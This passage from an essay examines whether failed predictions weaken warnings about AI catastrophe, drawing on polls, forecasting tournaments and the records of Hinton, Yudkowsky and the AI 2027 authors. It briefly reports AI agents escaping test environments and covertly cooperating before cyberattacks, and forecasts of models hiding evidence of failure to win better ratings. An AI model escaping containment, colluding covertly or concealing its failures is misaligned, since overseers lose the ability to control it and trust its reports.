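If the repairs work, there may be no large wave of attacks, and some people will conclude that Mythos Preview was another stunt. Anthropic is better placed to answer them than the Y2K engineers were, because each repaired flaw leaves a public record that outsiders can examine to judge what an attacker could have done with the flaw.

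### The autumn of 2026

During the summer, AI systems began to do on a small scale what people had warned about. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that models had escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI agents had covertly cooperated before carrying out cyberattacks. BetaKit's *Are AI labs "gambling with our lives"?* (2026) reported that one target was Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to slow AI development.

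These incidents are the closest AI warnings have come to being confirmed, and a confirmed warning should change a listener's beliefs much more than a false alarm does. They are good evidence that capable systems will sometimes act against their makers' wishes, a possibility many people had dismissed as science fiction. They are much weaker evidence that such a system could defeat humanity, since people detected these agents and stopped them.

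On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, publicly resigned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him accusing the companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Coxon added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had more than 70 million views by the next day, according to PBS News Hour.

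Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend), replied that Coxon was right about what people in the companies believed. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10%, though the Center for AI Safety notes that he judged current models low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, calling the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

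Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano, an influential safety researcher, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe. Listeners learn more from a warning by someone who used to be more optimistic than from the same warning by someone who has always given it, because the second person might have given it regardless of the evidence.

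On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Thirteen months earlier his advisers had declared the "doomer" case disproved. Reuters reported that the White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The Center for AI Safety reported that November's midterm elections had favoured candidates who backed AI regulation.

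The commitments are voluntary, so they show only that officials and companies thought it wise to look concerned. Still, the episode suggests that a failed promise can damage a warning's credibility with government for only about a year, at least when new evidence arrives.

### The accusation returns

The alarm over Coxon's resignation revived accusations of crying wolf from the left and the right. David Strom, a conservative columnist, had called AI doom "Y2K, climate change and COVID" in one package. His *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped* (2026) argues that the companies are using fear to build a cartel, but concedes that AI has real dangers, above all its power to control information. Jones, whose group campaigns against AI's present harms, says that Coxon and Hubinger gave no evidence for their claims and calls the affair criti-hype.

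Jones's list of failed predictions includes Bill Gates saying in 2004 that spam would be gone within two years, Mark Zuckerberg saying that people would soon live and work in the metaverse, and Musk promising a man on Mars within ten years. These are all promises, and none came from anyone who warned of extinction in September 2026. Jones treats "tech bros" as a single source with a single record, which is a clear case of spillover. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, similarly argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable.

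Critics have a reasonable point about incentives. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes it more carefully than most in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He allows that the danger may be real, but observes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that a technology able to end civilisation sounds like a good investment. He adds that the 2023 letter expressed much the same fears three and a half years earlier, before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

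A company's claim is weak evidence if the company would profit from it whether or not it was true. This is a reason not to treat Anthropic's warnings as embarrassing admissions that must be true, but it is not a reason to think they are false. Warning that your own product is dangerous is also an unusual way to sell it. When Thomas Edison staged demonstrations in the 1880s of how deadly alternating current was, he was attacking a rival's product. Resigning is a bigger sacrifice than issuing a press release, although a researcher with 70 million readers has gained something too.

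Gary Marcus thinks that people who said AGI was close exaggerated what current systems could do, and that the public may therefore ignore warnings once real AGI comes. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he treats Coxon as a credible witness to what people inside the companies believe, but he does not think that working there gives anyone expertise in war or extinction. He has never seen an adequate account of how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone.

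This demand is fair, and more evidence about software flaws cannot meet it. Marcus also complains that investors put in billions more every time somebody predicts doom, but he offers no evidence that they would otherwise have invested less. His own forecasts of what AI could not do have held up poorly enough that readers should be equally skeptical of both sides.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), the political scientist John Mueller complains that a warning stated as a percentage is harder to refute than one stated with certainty. He recalls that the scholar Hans Morgenthau wrote in 1979 that a nuclear world war was coming and that "I do not believe that anything can be done to prevent it". Today's alarmists put the risk at 10%, Mueller writes, so if everyone is still alive in ten years they can boast of having been "90 percent right".

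A decade without disaster would count slightly against Hubinger and in favour of a sceptic who had put the risk at 1%. Mueller is right that a single forecast of this kind is almost impossible to score. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do by a given year are much easier to check, and people who warn of extinction usually make those too.

Mueller also approvingly quotes a newspaper editorial's claim that societies can restrain a dangerous innovation once they decide to. If such restraint explains why the predicted nuclear war never came, some of the alarms on his list may have helped prevent the harm they described, and he should not count them as simple failures.

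### Did the public stop believing?

If Roose and Marcus are right about audiences, concern about AI should have fallen as the years passed without a catastrophe. Polls can test this only roughly. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinions of AI is rare because most surveys are run only once. The best series on concern about extinction comes from YouGov (2023), which asked more than 20,000 Americans in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and has repeated the question since.

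| Poll | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 19% | 46% |
| YouGov, November 2023 | 18% | 43% |
| YouGov, March 2025 | 14% | 37% |
| YouGov, June 2025 | 16% | 43% |

Concern fell by about nine points in two years and was much the same in December 2024 as in March 2025, so Roose was describing a real decline when he said that people were starting to discount the warnings. The decline may have been a cry-wolf effect. But the first poll came days after the pause letter, when the subject was all over the news, and worry about most things fades as coverage does. Millions of people had also begun using chatbots in the meantime and found them useful and not especially frightening. By June 2025 concern had risen most of the way back, although no catastrophe had occurred in the three months since March.

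GPT-5 came out five weeks after the June poll. There seems to be no later figure for all Americans on the same question until autumn 2026, but a YouGov survey from early 2026 found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. AI is a technology, so anyone worried about AI should also have said yes to this question. That puts concern about AI at 41% or a little less, within the margin of error of the 43% from before the launch.

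Other pollsters asked about AI in general, both before and after GPT-5's launch. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed Americans in June 2025, two months before the launch, and asked again a year later for *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Gallup has run a yearly survey with Bentley University since 2023, and *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports the latest results.

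| What people said | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | 31% | 39% |

The administration's verdict on the "doomers" does not seem to have persuaded the public. Neither series shows a fall after August 2025, and Gallup's shows a clear rise. Polls taken a year apart could have missed a brief dip in the autumn of 2025, but a Yahoo News survey that YouGov conducted that October shows no sign of one. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% of the adults in that survey thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would become impossible to control.

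The polls do not show that people believed the warnings because of who gave them. Much of the worry is about jobs. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, as did 71% in Pew's. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published the day after the White House accord, found 73% at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents doing so on their own.

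People can also be concerned about something they think very unlikely, and the wording of a question can double the share of people who agree. In an early summer 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought human extinction from AI likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). That is half the share in the October survey, but most other measures rose or held steady in between, so the difference probably comes from the question and the sample.

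In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of the whole sample thought AI would probably end humanity but did not name it, while about 2% thought so and did. The tornado studies distinguished believing a warning from acting on it, and the gap here is very large. It can be explained without a false alarm, since people may see nothing they could do.

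Concern about AI ending humanity has grown among liberals but not conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about this. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Later that month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

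Liberals became more concerned, but conservatives, who had heard leaders they trusted say that the warnings had been proven wrong, did not. This resembles the experiment on COVID-19 models, in which criticism changed minds only when it came from an unexpected source, except that here a predictable source may have kept its own side from becoming more worried. Liberals may also have grown more anxious because the AI companies had drawn close to a president they dislike. The polls are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Under either explanation, party loyalty has affected whether Americans believe the warnings more than any record of past predictions has.

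The cry-wolf effect would first damage trust in the researchers who give the warnings, but no repeated survey seems to measure that trust. The nearest measures are of trust in companies. Gallup found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

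No experiment has tested whether failed predictions weaken warnings about AI. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment showed people headlines about catastrophe, but none about an earlier prediction that had failed. For now, the best evidence is that Americans remained about as worried about AI as they had been at the start, after three years of alarms, one embarrassing product launch and an official declaration that the danger was imaginary. They distrust the people who run AI companies, and 86% of them would require those companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development.

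## Whose record on AI should carry weight in judging its dangers?

Few people can work out whether a very capable AI system would escape human control, so most must decide whom to trust. Many look at how a person's earlier predictions turned out. But nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes, because none has happened. Anyone who cites a record assumes that skill at predicting other things, usually dates or test scores, carries over to predicting catastrophe.

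### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) describes an attempt to test that assumption through a tournament of 169 people, held from June to October 2022. About half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The rest were "superforecasters", who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on questions that came due within two years. Participants made forecasts alone, argued about them in teams and revised them. Since nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, the institute rewarded people on long-range questions for predicting what the other participants would say.

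Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median estimates. Extinction here means that fewer than 5,000 people survive.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

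The experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 about eight times higher than the superforecasters did, and few people in either group changed their minds after months of discussion.

The last row comes from a follow-up survey that only some participants answered. Without the assumption about AGI, they had given 0.225% and 2%, a ninefold gap, and the gap was still sixfold when they assumed AGI would arrive by 2070. So most of the disagreement was about how dangerous AGI would be, which evidence about when it will arrive cannot settle.

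The AI experts were about thirty volunteers, and they were probably more worried than most AI researchers. Across all subjects, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the answer format. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds ("one in so many") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The institute's staff expected the format to affect forecasters less, but the tournament did not test this.

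### The scores three years later

By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions, and it reports the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Four of the scored questions were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and when it would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

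| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. Together, the four outcomes probably don't favour the experts by much more than each does alone, which is between two to one and four to one. Bayes' rule would give about 65 to one if the outcomes were independent, but all four reflect the fact that language models improved faster than almost anyone expected.

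The experts forecast climate technology less accurately than the superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Experts in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI. The AI results alone are therefore not enough to conclude that experts forecast better.

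Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

The correlations between accuracy on these questions and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, so neither sceptics nor people who fear AI can claim that the best forecasters agree with them. One reason is that forecasters who were very worried about AI and those who were not gave much the same answers to the shorter-run questions, so their scores could not differ much.

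One result did favour the sceptics. Participants who best predicted the other participants' answers gave lower estimates of risk. Among superforecasters, the top fifth put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for the whole group. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters mainly did well at predicting each other, and they are a small community who had often discussed such questions together. Their success at this is therefore weak evidence that they can predict the future.

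In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the tournament's peer-reviewed report, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when there is less risk of an embarrassing result. That may be so, but someone who honestly thinks AI is fairly safe until it surpasses people, and extremely dangerous afterwards, would produce the same pattern of forecasts.

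The teams also recorded their reasons, and according to Hadshar, one argument against expecting advanced AI soon was that people had forecast it badly in the past. This was a sensible argument after half a century of missed dates. The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nobody knows how much the argument affected the forecasts, but remembering failed promises seems to have helped people underestimate what came next.

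### Errors in both directions

AI researchers have made the same kind of mistake about their own field. In surveys in 2016 and 2022, they gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 2,778 researchers surveyed in late 2023 put that date at 2047, 13 years earlier than the forecast from about a year before.

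These dates are uncertain and vary with how the question is asked. Researchers asked when machines could do every occupation gave a later date, 2116, although a machine that beats people at every task ought to be able to do every job. Their median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, even though their date forecasts changed a great deal.

Since then, forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress, sometimes in the same exercise. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, forecasters expected 62% and the best system reached 82%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software faults,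 they expected 88% and the best system reached 81%.

AI systems can also go from failing most of a benchmark to solving nearly all of it before forecasters have time to revise their predictions. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI, a Chinese technology news outlet, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%.

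People who worry about AI also underestimate it. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls publishing an explanation of why expected dates for AGI were moving later. The evidence had reversed by the time he finished the research, and he says the explanation may be the worst-timed thing he has ever published.

### Do sceptics get off more lightly?

Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This was a bad miss, but hardly anyone outside the forecasting world noticed. Newspapers still bring up Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. These examples suggest that people forgive an underestimate of AI more easily than an overestimate.

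There are plausible reasons for such a difference. Critics can point out that a prediction has failed once the year it named has passed, but "not for a long time" gives them no date to check. By the time a sceptic turns out to be wrong, other people are busy with the new technology, and the sceptic can start using it too without drawing attention to the mistake. People who paid for needless precautions also remember the expense.

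The support for the idea is anecdotal, though, and some evidence points the other way. The students in the road-salting experiment seemed to lose patience with a forecaster who missed freezing nights. Collections of foolish predictions also include many by sceptics. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman wrote that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. People still tease him about it, although he won a Nobel prize in 2008.

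Standard scoring rules penalize missed events and false alarms equally. The Brier score squares the gap between the stated probability and what happened, so a forecaster who gave 2% to an event that occurred gets the same penalty, 0.96, as one who gave 98% to an event that did not. Researchers could test directly whether audiences also treat these mistakes alike by showing people both forecasters and asking which they would trust next.

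### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 in Toronto, Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. He said it would take ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that two other leading AI researchers were on stage and neither objected.

Hinton's ten years are now up. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Fortune* that the average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025 and that demand is growing. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 400 radiologists by 2025, 55% more than in 2016. If teaching hospitals had taken Hinton's advice, the shortage of radiologists would now be worse.

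In May 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only reading images. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* also reports him saying that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. The experts Tetlock studied used the same defence, and it only partly holds here. Software has become much better at reading scans, as Hinton expected, but he had drawn a conclusion about jobs from a claim about images, and it is unclear when, if ever, that conclusion will come true.

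Gans separates Hinton's prediction about what the software would do from his recommendation to stop training radiologists. The recommendation was the worse mistake because it also depended on assumptions about what else radiologists do and how quickly hospitals change, and Hinton had no special knowledge of either.

Some people hold the remark against Hinton's warnings. A trainee radiologist writing in The New Republic in 2024, after Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics, set the failed forecast beside his newer reputation as an alarmist. The comparison is fair if a warning depends on AI quickly taking over work throughout the economy, because Hinton misjudged that speed. It is much less relevant to the danger that a single system might escape its makers' control, which doesn't depend on wide adoption.

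### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone, has the most disputed record. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who also takes the danger seriously, collected some of its failures in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He wanted to persuade people not to rely on Yudkowsky's estimates more than on those of any other clever person who had thought about the subject for years.

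In 1999, at about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and thought it would lead to extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build a machine that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement, with little computing power, having an insight that let their program rewrite itself. When pressed on the size of the jump, he suggested that economic output might rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson thought computing power and data mattered more, and later events have supported his view.

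Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a full tally would look better. He gave about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something in the post. After a long argument with readers, he conceded that he should have explained how he chose the cases, and that he might drop one about the mathematics of rational choice. He stood by the nanotechnology example. Some readers had compared it to a silly school essay, but it involved founding an organisation and years of work.

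The best reply was that most people with clean records on AI have them because they never made a large claim. Someone who opens up a new subject will make mistakes that nobody else was in a position to make. On this view, Yudkowsky's record is a reason to take his ideas seriously, even if his probabilities should carry less weight. Garfinkel answered that being the first to see a possibility does not make someone the best judge of how likely it is, and that by 2022 the open question was whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%.

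How much weight Yudkowsky's record should carry depends on what the reader wants to know. He was worth listening to in 2005 on whether AI could ever be dangerous, when few others were discussing it. But his numerical estimates of the danger deserve very little extra weight, because his confident forecasts have been wrong more than once in the same direction.

His central idea, that AI would speed up its own development, has since held up better than the basement scenario. Evidence that AI is accelerating AI research emerged in 2026, but the acceleration is happening over months and at companies with enormous computing resources.

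### "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company whose AI takes over its coding, then its research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. It has two endings, one in which the company slows down and another in which the race goes on. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year, while their medians, the dates they thought as likely to be too early as too late, were somewhat later. The distinction is sound, since 2027 can be more likely than any other year but less likely than all later years combined. But anyone who puts a year in a title should expect readers to take it as the forecast, and the note appeared more than seven months after publication.

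The table shows how their forecasts changed. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the original timelines, records the shift to later dates, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records the first shift back towards earlier ones. The project is the authors' own organisation, and Eli Lifland is one of the authors.

| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely single year |
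| January 2026 | AI does all of a company's coding | Kokotajlo: even chance by late 2029. Lifland: by early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | The same | Kokotajlo: by mid-2028. Lifland: earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | AI replaces a company's human researchers | Kokotajlo: even chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The same | All the authors: probably during 2027 |

The AI Futures Project has also graded its own forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, judged that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in the scenario, and the project raised that figure to about 75% in August. OpenAI's yearly revenue had reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a forecast of 85%. The leading company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, against a forecast of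 three to nine. The project also admitted that a graph published with the scenario had contained an error.

Authors are not the best judges of their own forecasts, but an outside assessment was also fairly favorable. A reader who followed 53 of the scenario's claims for a year rated 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four as behind. The other 22 showed only early signs of coming true or were too early to test.

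In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by then. They said the model had been wrong and looked for the reasons.

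The estimate covers one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It is therefore too early to say the scenario has been proved right, just as it was too early to say it had been proved wrong in January, when its authors were moving their dates later.

Their revisions are a good sign, because they moved in both directions and came with reasons. The authors have also made a forecast that anyone can soon check, a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Suppose a sceptic gives it 5%. If it arrives in time, the result will favour an author who said 65% over the sceptic by thirteen to one, and if it doesn't, the result will favour the sceptic by about 2.7 to one. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows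 AI down, however, so a pause would leave both predictions untested.

### From dates to dangers

For AI to cause a catastrophe, someone has to build a sufficiently capable system, the system or its users have to do something terrible, and everyone else has to fail to stop them. Nearly all the records above concern only whether and when someone will build it, so they are good evidence about how much time there is. Even if the superforecasters became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, by their own figures they should raise their estimate of extinction by 2100 only from about 0.2% to 1%, well short of the experts' 6%.

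Someone's record of predicting AI capabilities has some indirect bearing on how far to trust their view of its dangers, because some arguments for safety are claims about what AI cannot do. In the tournament, sceptical teams argued that killing everyone would be too difficult to organise and that millions of people live in remote places. Someone who has repeatedly underrated AI may be underrating it in these arguments too. But the same teams also argued that people would not hand critical systems over to AI because it would be too risky. That is a forecast about institutions, which a record of predicting Olympiad medals does not help to assess.

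Building AI does not make someone a good judge of its dangers. The AI experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) were often highly skilled in machine learning but knew little of the safety research, and those who knew least about it worried least. Learning the arguments may have made people worry, or worried people may have sought out the arguments. The results fit either explanation, so they don't show that the worried experts are right, but they are a reason not to assume that an eminent engineer's lack of worry is an informed judgment.

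The most relevant records would be of forecasts about how AI systems behave. *AI 2027* makes a few. It predicted that by late 2025 models would often flatter their users and, in staged tests, would sometimes hide evidence that they had failed in order to get better ratings. It also predicted no more unprompted outbursts as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Its authors concede a possible counterexample from July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler", though users had partly provoked it. People worried about AI and their critics could both make such predictions, for example about how often agents will break out of test environments and how quickly people will catch them.

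The tournament's next large set of forecasts can be checked in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. That would be some evidence that the experts are better at predicting when AGI will arrive, but the two groups would still disagree about what the machines would do.
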